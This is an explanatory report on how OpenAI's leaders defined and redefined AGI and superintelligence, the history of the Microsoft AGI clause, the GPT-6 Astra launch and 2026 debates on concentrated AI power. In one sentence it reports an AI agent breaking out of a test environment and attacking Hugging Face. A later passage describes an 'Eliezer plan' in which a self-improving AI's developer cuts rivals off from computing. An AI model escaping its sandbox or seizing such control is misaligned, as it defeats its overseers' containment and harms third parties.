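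To avoid the same confusion over superintelligence, Altman offered a "candidate definition". A system would qualify if it could do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one using AI. This is a very high bar because the AI alone must beat a human and an AI working together. Chess computers reached that stage some time ago. For a while a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. In a September 2025 interview, reposted as *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025), Altman had used a lower bar, which was making scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. He thought AI might plausibly reach it in another couple of years.

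His proposal did not settle the matter even inside OpenAI. In April 2026, Brockman still spoke of AGI as being in the future, saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" (quoted by Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

### The argument and its premises

Altman argues that AGI will arrive quietly because the threshold for it is fuzzy, institutions adapt slowly, people get used to new abilities, and progress continues well past AGI.

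OpenAI has used at least three definitions of AGI, and Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reported that Altman has admitted to having several himself. The lack of an agreed threshold explains only why nobody can name the day AGI arrives. If the threshold is low enough, AGI arrives early and changes little almost by definition, whereas a system that met the Charter's definition could do most paid work as soon as employers chose to use it. If people agree that AGI has already arrived without agreeing on the threshold, they have learned nothing about what the stronger kind of system would do.

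There is good evidence that institutions adapt slowly, some of it from OpenAI. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how far the company was from replacing its own email and Slack messages with AI agents that settled most things among themselves. "Very far," Altman said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He suspected this was because nobody there had tried, since people "get stuck in their own ways of doing things". He also expected patients to want a human doctor even where the AI doctor was better. In August 2026 he said he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 and had been wrong, because "the economy just has so much inertia". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* also reports that he was grateful for the inertia, since it would make the transition smoother.

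Inertia delays changes that need customers, managers or regulators to cooperate, but it has much less effect on what AI can do without them. In July 2026, for example, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI laboratories also have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly in their own research, which is the use Altman considers most significant. Slow adoption can also let unused capabilities build up. Altman told a16z that the "overhang of capability" was now very big. He said most people knew only what ChatGPT could do, programmers using OpenAI's coding tool Codex knew more, and a few scientists thought even those programmers had no idea what AI could do. Such a gap may close fast once one firm in an industry starts using the capabilities that already exist and its rivals have to follow.

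It is more doubtful that people have got used to AI. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that they have mostly found ways to ignore it, which would explain their calm. He added that even someone who writes about AI for a living hadn't had time to learn what the newest models could do. He also pointed out that people loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, so it would mean little if they still did so in the 2030s. In any case, getting used to something means noticing it less, and a programmer who no longer marvels at a machine that writes code can still lose a job to it.

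Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that people can't adapt to some changes, because those changes kill them or take away their means to compete. Earlier tools made people more capable, and people then found new work. If AI is better at the new work too, that history is a poor guide. Altman's answer is that humans are "hard-wired to care about other people". He told Cowen that the best chess players don't mind that computers are far better, because they care about beating the person across the board. That is a good reason to expect people to keep playing chess, and probably to keep working as nurses and priests. It is a weaker reason to expect them to keep working as accountants, because accountants' clients mainly want the accounts to be right.

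The last premise, that progress continues well past AGI, lets Altman predict both a quiet arrival and a later upheaval, but his dates imply that the quiet period would be short. In September 2024 he had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and two thousand days from then is early 2030. Heath reported that he had also suggested AGI could come as soon as 2025, so the quiet years and the start of the upheaval would fit into about five years. By September 2025, using the lower bar of superhuman discoveries, he had shortened the wait to a couple of years. If progress is that fast, society's slowness to change no longer protects it, because that slowness delays new laws and safeguards as well as disruption.

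### Is the Turing test a fair comparison?

The Turing test and AGI were both famous goals that seemed impossibly far off and had vague boundaries. People lost interest in the test soon after machines passed it, and Altman has been imprecise about when that was. He told Cowen that GPT-3, released in 2020, gave the first "glimmer" of passing the "spiritual Turing test", but the brief public panic he described to a16z sounds like the reaction to ChatGPT more than two years later. If AGI's boundary is equally vague, there may be no day on which everyone notices that it has arrived.

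But the Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A program could pass it with small talk, without automating any work, so employers would have no reason to change anything. The Charter's test for AGI is economic. Employers might still be slow to adopt a system that met it, but the calm after the Turing test was passed is not evidence that they would be, because passing that test gave employers nothing to adopt.

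It is also doubtful that so little happened. By October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Torenberg, and Altman suggested that OpenAI's data centres might be the biggest infrastructure project in history. These large effects came within three years because the models were useful. Passing the test was a by-product of that usefulness, and AGI is supposed to be very useful.

In the same interview, Altman said his personal equivalent of the Turing test had always been "when AI can do science", which he called "a real change to the world". He saw small examples of this in GPT-5 and expected important discoveries within two years. He therefore distinguishes between a milestone that only impresses people and one that changes the world, and AGI can pass with little disruption only if it is the first kind.

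### Lower expectations, or the same forecast under another name?

Many listeners took the DealBook remarks as a retreat. The Verge's podcast episode *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024) described an "about-face" in a "goalpost-moving AI industry", the same week OpenAI began selling a $200 monthly subscription. Heath wrote that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to call superintelligence what they used to call AGI. He noted that this was convenient, since declaring AGI could free OpenAI from parts of its deal with Microsoft.

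James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, saw a different motive in *The Gentle Singularity*. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats it as a serious essay that was also meant to persuade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned of mass unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. Pethokoukis argued that people are less likely to resist superintelligence if it sounds inevitable and incremental. He was still sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. Mowshowitz was harsher. He found it hard not to read parts of the essay as a request to be left unregulated.

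Altman sometimes had reason to lower expectations. In January 2025, rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he was trying to calm the hype. But he still predicted radical change. That same month, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) reported that he believed his unborn child would never be smarter than AI. In June he told young founders that in ten or twenty years, unless something went hugely wrong, everyone would have "unimaginable super intelligence", according to a transcript in The Singju Post. His spending reflected these predictions, and he told a16z that OpenAI would not be building so aggressively if its current model were all it would ever have.

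This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Altman had lost faith in the long-run forecast. It does not answer the narrower charge that he had lowered the bar for AGI. In early 2024 an AGI had to change the world to deserve the name, and by the end of 2025 he was content to say that several had been built and little had happened. Most of what he and his colleagues once said about AGI had a counterpart under superintelligence:

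| | Earlier, about AGI | 2024–2025, about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (2018) | Runs a country, company or laboratory better than any person with AI help (December 2025) |
| Danger | A late race could leave no time for safety precautions (2018) | Many safety concerns come after AGI, on the way to superintelligence (December 2024) |
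| Power | Risk of an "AGI dictatorship" (2017) | Must be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country" (June 2025) |
| OpenAI's purpose | To make sure AGI benefits everyone (2015 onwards) | "We are a superintelligence research company" (June 2025) |

The move to talking about superintelligence began before the calmer interviews, since OpenAI's leaders were already warning about it in 2023. Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention AGI. Siegler noticed this in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* and wondered whether superintelligence was the step beyond AGI or a new name for parts of it. When OpenAI's leaders discussed dangers, it was mostly the step beyond, since OpenAI had long expected the worst dangers to come from systems far above human level. It looks more like a new name in their economic promises, because AGI as the Charter defined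 it could already do most paid work.

The Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival applied to AGI. Altman made no such promise about superintelligence in these interviews and essays, although he said the danger now lay there. He had also stopped talking about one company capturing the light cone. He told Cowen that the most likely way for the world to get dramatically better was for OpenAI to put "a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody", cheaply. But he also said that the most money would eventually come from new science of a kind "you can only do with the smartest model".

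## How "AGI" lost its role as a contract term and a milestone

Until April 2026, OpenAI stood to gain money by declaring that it had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 (Fortune, 2025), and had rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Some of those rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI, under what became known as the AGI clause. The companies rewrote the clause at least twice before dropping it.

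### A licence for everything short of AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power. Its announcement said that building a product to sell would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" meant that Microsoft could sell what OpenAI developed before AGI, but the licence would not cover AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement and follows the wording in later documents.

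According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI had explained on its website by 2023 that its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, using the Charter's definition. Such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The reasoning was the same as for the 2019 profit cap, except that the nonprofit would keep the technology as well as the excess returns.

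Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI had declared AGI. OpenAI's wording excluded only the AGI system, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models. Willison writes that all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also reports that a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access. Nobody outside the companies can settle this because, as the newsletter Enlightened Spectator points out, the original agreement is not public. Even losing only the AGI system would have hurt Microsoft, because customers soon move to the newest model.

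In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors, that the contract also contained a financial test. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the Charter's definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn the money. Neither company has announced the test, and the evidence for it is The Information's reporting.

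The test is an odd definition of intelligence. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* objected that the companies could have tied their partnership to profits and left AGI out. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because accountants can measure profit, while a court would struggle to decide whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The number also made sense, since OpenAI could leave the deal only once its technology could earn enough to pay the early backers everything they might claim.

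Thurrott argued that the clause favoured Microsoft, which took 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue even though OpenAI had never made a profit. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so it was many years away from earning $100 billion. But the reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits. OpenAI might have used a forecast to argue that it had this ability long before it earned the money, and Microsoft would presumably have disputed the forecast.

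### A panel of experts, then no clause

Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and Fortune wrote that observers saw OpenAI's sole right to decide as possible leverage over its partner. In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new terms also reduced what Microsoft could lose:

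- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its rights would be exclusive only until AGI, as would its cloud service Azure's hold on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build on the models.
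- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power.

The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had reached AGI, but there was still no published test for AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not publishing a clear definition, criteria or the names of panel members. The following February, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", but they still had not made that definition public.

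Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. The rate is 20%, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and the companies did not disclose the cap.

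Neither company mentioned AGI in its announcement. Willison and Ars Technica's reporter both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. The companies also didn't explain in the announcements what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which had also depended on AGI. Brockman removed most of the doubt in September by telling reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

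| Version | Who decides that AGI has arrived | Test | What changes at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's website, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | The Charter's definition | AGI falls outside Microsoft's licences |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Not reported | The Charter's definition, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI can end some agreements |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | Unpublished | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and rights to research methods end |
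| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing in the published terms |

### What a declaration was worth

OpenAI expected revenue of about $4 billion in 2024, so the fifth it shared with Microsoft would be about $800 million a year. If revenue grew to $100 billion, that share would be $20 billion a year. A verified declaration of AGI under the October 2025 terms would have ended those payments and let OpenAI sell through Microsoft's competitors. The right to declare AGI helped OpenAI in negotiations even when unused, because Microsoft had to consider what would happen if OpenAI used it.

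A company that can leave a contract once it reaches AGI benefits if people accept a low bar for AGI, which is why Heath had found Altman's calmer talk about AGI in December 2024 convenient. Later that month, The Information reported that Altman was negotiating major changes to the partnership with Microsoft, including Microsoft's stake, exclusivity and share of revenue, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. In September 2026, the blog Tech Trenches still suspected a financial motive, and mentioned the change in OpenAI's payments alongside Brockman's talk of an "AGI era".

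The simplest form of this suspicion does not fit what OpenAI did, because the company never formally declared AGI while a declaration could have saved it money. In a Forbes profile in early 2026, Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that he did not think anyone was close to AGI, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. It would have been strange for Altman to back away from his claim at that point if he had been preparing a declaration.

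Altman's complaints about the word "AGI" are also poor evidence that he planned to use the clause, because they began by March 2024, months before the reported negotiations. The term's vagueness suited OpenAI while its own board decided what counted as AGI, but became a handicap once outside experts had to agree. In 2025, Microsoft could have quoted his complaints to argue that the term was too vague for the panel to verify anything.

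The clause more plausibly made OpenAI's leaders careful about claiming literally that the company had built AGI. Such a claim could have started a dispute with its largest investor, whereas a joke or a "spiritual" statement committed the company to nothing. Once the clause was gone, the literal claim carried no contractual risk and could help launch a product. The only evidence for this explanation is the order of events, but it fits that order better than the idea that Altman was lowering the bar to escape the deal.

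### Five levels, and none of them called AGI

OpenAI had tried to replace the single milestone with something more precise. In July 2024 it shared a scale of five levels with Bloomberg:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents take actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators help to invent things.
5. Organizations do the work of an entire organisation.

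Fortune (2024) asked which of OpenAI's levels counted as AGI. It might be the fourth, if an AI helped to invent a cure for cancer, or a sixth that OpenAI had not listed. It was also unclear where superintelligence belonged. Google DeepMind had published a very different scale the year before, with no level for doing the work of an organisation.

The levels do help separate abilities that "AGI" lumps together, such as holding a conversation and running a company, which differ in more than degree. But the boundaries between levels are vague too. For example, an agent that books a restaurant table and one that spends a week rebuilding a company's software both take actions, even though only the second could threaten a software engineer's job.

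OpenAI similarly wrote in late 2024, when explaining why it wanted to restructure, that it had learned to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". If progress has no end point, the company has a reason to keep raising money after any particular model. This view of the technology may well be sensible, but it also suited a company that was about to ask investors for far more capital.

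In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). That same month he told Bloomberg that AGI was "a very sloppy term"; even so, PYMNTS ran its report of the interview under a headline about a new model passing the "AGI threshold". Altman's two remarks are awkward together, because it is hard to be confident about building something without a fairly clear idea of what would count as having built it.

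By August, Altman had moved further from the word. Asked on CNBC about OpenAI's new model GPT-5 and AGI, he said "I think it's not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super* (2025). Goldman described a wider change in Silicon Valley, where people who had talked constantly about AGI at the start of the year were now avoiding it. Some of them had no contract with Microsoft, which is another reason to doubt that the clause alone explains Altman's language. Two months later, OpenAI signed an agreement that required a panel to decide when the company had reached AGI.

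### September 2026: "Welcome to the AGI era"

The term AGI came back in the summer of 2026. In August Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system that would count as AGI. On 1 September Alex Heath released an interview with him as the first episode of the podcast Sources (the date is from the podcast's *Trailer*). In it Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

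Altman had not given up the idea, though. Axios (2026) reported that at a preview of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, for important customers, he said he expected it to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Invention is the fourth of OpenAI's five levels, so he seems to have had his own answer to Fortune's question.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company trained it on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far, and that other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Astra was designed to work directly inside other software. In demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said it could also lay out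 a circuit board and draft a tax return. Astra had also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

At the press briefing, Brockman said that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He said that readers could decide for themselves, but "I think we're there" (The Washington Post, quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Earlier, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

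*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) noted that this was the president's opinion and that the company made no official claim. The distinction is easy to miss because Brockman was speaking at OpenAI's own launch, to reporters it had invited, and his closing sentence was bound to become the headline.

### What outside specialists replied

Brockman pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares how well AI systems and people handle unfamiliar problems. He posted that the benchmark was "now saturated", meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

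Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He doubted there would ever be a single test for something general. He was also confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Such failures would disprove a claim that Astra had matched every human ability. They would matter less under the Charter's definition, because a system could fail at some things children find easy and still do most paid work better than adults.

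Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized OpenAI's definitions instead. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. This makes progress hard to measure, because work that AI makes very cheap loses much of its market value, and the most valuable work left is whatever AI still does badly. The share of valuable work that AI can do might therefore stay below half for years even as its abilities grow.

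Johnson had a different objection to "generally smarter than humans", the definition in Altman's February 2023 essay. She asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" and also under what conditions and with which tools. She did not think the public evidence showed Astra to be AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. By the same reasoning, the evidence could not show that Astra fell short of AGI.

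OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures how well models do economically valuable tasks, which comes close to the Charter's definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the company left GDPval out of the Astra launch materials. OpenAI's president therefore announced the AGI era without the company's most relevant evidence for or against it. OpenAI may have omitted the benchmark because Astra scored poorly or because the test was outdated.

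Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells OpenAI much of its hardware, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Hours later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting a corporate takeover of a scientific question. The research and advisory firm Forrester criticised both men in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It thought Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, and objected that Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI but then turned to a list of ten requirements, several of them closer to superintelligence. Companies that sell AI benefit if the bar for AGI is low, while critics who have bet against the technology may be tempted to raise it.

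Musser explains how the meaning of "AGI" drifted in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The researchers who used the term early on wanted machines with broad abilities, at a time when most of the field built narrow ones. Many people now also expect AGI to be superhuman. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats the breadth of a machine's abilities as separate from their level. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they could barely form a sentence. AGI therefore arrived years before Astra. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in a 2023 essay that it was already here.

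Two other early AGI researchers disagreed. Joscha Bach argued that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas current models need most of the internet and vast computing power. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach's standard concerns how efficiently a system learns, but an employer choosing between a worker and a machine cares about cost and results. Goertzel was judging Astra by his own work, which may not include the kind of mathematics in which OpenAI reported a new result.

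### Do the statements fit together?

Between December 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI's leaders said that they had built AGI, that they had not literally done so, that it would come by the end of the year and that it was already here.

Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. Altman can think the term useless and still answer an interviewer who insists on using it. If AGI covers a wide range of ability, one person may count Astra as AGI while another waits for something stronger. Altman may have had a higher standard than Brockman did. He was talking to TIME about an internal system, and in the week of the launch he told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

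But the statements do not work as forecasts. In early 2026 Altman said that AGI needed many more breakthroughs, and by September Brockman thought it had arrived. Either OpenAI had made those breakthroughs in about half a year, or the two men meant different things by AGI. Brockman left his audience to define the term themselves, and a forecast made that way can hardly fail, because someone's definition will always fit.

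It is also hard to defend calling AGI an irrelevant marketing term and then using it to market a model in the same week. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) thought that Brockman was treating the word as a marketing term, and found OpenAI "flippant". He objected that people would read the headlines and expect the world to change overnight, when nothing would. Altman had been predicting since 2024 that AGI's arrival would be undramatic. If he was right, "Welcome to the AGI era" was a grand way to announce something most people would barely notice.

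### Promises that depend on the word

"AGI" still matters legally, even without the Microsoft clause. OpenAI's mission still refers to AGI, and the for-profit company must advance that mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The mission is also in the company's certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring. OpenAI's directors therefore have a legal duty that depends on a term its president calls spiritual and its chief executive calls irrelevant. It is hard to tell whether that duty now concerns a technology that already exists or one still to come.

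The Charter's promise to assist a careful rival is weakened more, because its typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years. If Brockman is right that AGI arrived around September 2026, the two years began around September 2024. Several companies were then building similar models, and Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates in the same week as Astra. Without an agreed test, OpenAI could not have known which of them was closest, and nobody else could have shown that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

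Few people will miss the clause's wording, but it had a public purpose, which was to keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial partner's hands and leave it with a nonprofit. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by Matt Levine in which OpenAI reaches superintelligence, pays its investors their capped returns, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. The first terms did resemble that scenario. Under the current terms, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 however capable the models become and whatever the nonprofit declares.

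Altman's complaint about the word is still fair, and OpenAI's own conduct that summer supports it. OpenAI has a separate set of safety thresholds, and it defines the "critical" level for cybersecurity fairly specifically, as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach that level, it delayed the release for more safety testing, and it later limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's opinion that Astra was AGI led to no comparable step. OpenAI could have rewritten its promise to assist a rival so that it used a threshold like this, but it had dropped the promise in April, when it also ended the AGI clause.

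## 2026: the case against a single superintelligence

In 2017 OpenAI's founders feared in private that one party might end up controlling the most powerful AI. In 2026 Altman and his colleagues repeatedly warned of this in public, usually about superintelligence rather than AGI. At the India AI summit in February, Altman said that concentrating the technology in one company or country could be ruinous.

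In April, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman published a personal post about his years at OpenAI. He wrote that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it* took its headline from the post. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring lets its owner dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. Altman thought the wish to be the one who controls AGI had a similar effect, and blamed it for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. At an earlier TED event, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, had shown him a picture of the ring and raised Musk's claim that it had corrupted Altman, while noting that the charge might also fit Musk, according to *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*.

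Altman proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody would have the ring. Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring because they don't trust anyone to use it. Altman wanted to keep building the technology and divide control of it, which is harder because someone has to hold that control while it is being divided.

### Too few hands

Later that month Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described two possible futures. In one, "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" hold the power. In the other, which he thought much better, people hold it "in a decentralized way". The first future includes several companies, so the existence of rivals to OpenAI would not be enough to prevent it. He promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power, and wrote that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, rather than the laboratories alone. But he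 could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some of its users' empowerment for the sake of resilience, society's ability to withstand the new risks.

In June, Altman returned to the subject in *Built for broad benefit*, written with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that a good future can't be one where a few institutions control most of the capability and most of the gains. They gave OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The first goal is in tension with the third, because a personal AGI spreads the use of AI, but an automated researcher would initially work for OpenAI, on improving its next model.

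Altman was more specific about the danger in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he worried most that AI might become so capable that people lost control of it, and that the world, in trying to prevent this, might put too much power in the hands of a few companies, models or individuals. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported the same concern two days later.

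Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. If governments limited superintelligence to one or two trusted developers because they thought it too dangerous for more, they might reduce the chance of an accident but create the concentration Altman feared. Letting everyone build it would avoid that concentration but give governments far more projects to watch.

That month OpenAI also started a blog on how a free society might have to change to protect individual rights. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opened the blog with a question from James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, about whether "parchment barriers" were enough to hold back the "spirit of power". Dean Ball was writing for himself, not the company, but the question also applies to OpenAI's principles. Madison answered that written limits hold only if separate institutions have both the means and the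 motive to resist one another. A promise by OpenAI to share power is likewise only a written limit unless somebody outside the company could enforce it.

### October: three endgames

On 19 October The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on a staff meeting held the week before. Altman had told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely:

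1. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce safety standards on every leading developer.
2. Under what Altman called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge or pool their research. The model is CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and the organisation would supply its AI to the countries taking part.
3. Under the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first developer whose AI could improve itself would gain overwhelming economic power. It would use this to cut its rivals off from computing and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

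Altman favoured the first. He said of the third, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that he included it only for completeness and thought OpenAI would have to choose within a year which path to promote. The Information relied on two people who knew what Altman had told staff, so the wording is second-hand. His preference matches what he has said publicly since 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed the same kind of agency.

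The names fit loosely. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the report, points out that in July Hassabis had proposed something much milder than a merger, an American standards body to which companies would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. In 2022, Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs to illustrate how drastic an act might be needed to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and explained that he was not really recommending it. The aim in his example was to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Altman described a company using the same act to get rid of competitors. Some employees took the use of Yudkowsky's name as a dig at Anthropic, because he has ties to some of its central figures.

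Each of the three paths puts one body in a commanding position. In the third, that body is a company that answers to nobody. In the second, it is a single developer backed by several governments, and the rivalry between companies would probably continue inside it as a struggle over who runs it. In the first, the companies stay separate, but one agency can stop any of them. This is the least dangerous of the three concentrations of power, since an agency that inspects AI but does not build it has little means of dominating anyone. But relying on such an agency means that Altman does not expect competing developers to keep one another safe without an authority above them.

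OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already preparing a small version of the first path. They planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI around the end of the year to support independent evaluators working inside each company, but had not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself. It would fall far short of an international inspectorate because it would be an industry body that its members could leave.

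### "A trillion AIs"

In an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Altman explained what he would like instead of a single winner. The podcast Cheeky Pint released the interview on 29 October and published a transcript, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). They first discussed serious flaws that AI models had just found in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Altman expected people to discover many more such flaws, and thought new companies might have to redesign routers, operating systems and applications from scratch. He then criticised the AI industry, including his own company, for failing to explain why its possible harms were worth risking. People hear about a new industrial revolution, he said, and imagine having no job and no "control, or choice, or freedom of my future".

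Altman said he would "much rather intuitively have a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. The technology analyst Michael Parekh, who quotes the remark, summarises Altman's reasoning as being that society, despite its flaws, is remarkably robust because its many members work together and keep one another in check (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). Altman had worried that AI would lead away from this, towards one centralised mind. He had come to think that teams of agents that check and compete with each other were more promising, and said OpenAI would push for them.

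That worry is surprising at first, because Altman had been predicting "many AGIs in the world" since 2023. But he could have expected several companies to build AGI and still have feared that each would end up with one enormous model doing all the thinking. Agents gave him a reason to expect something else, because a company can now put more computing into a hard problem by running a large group of agents on it instead of waiting for a much bigger model.

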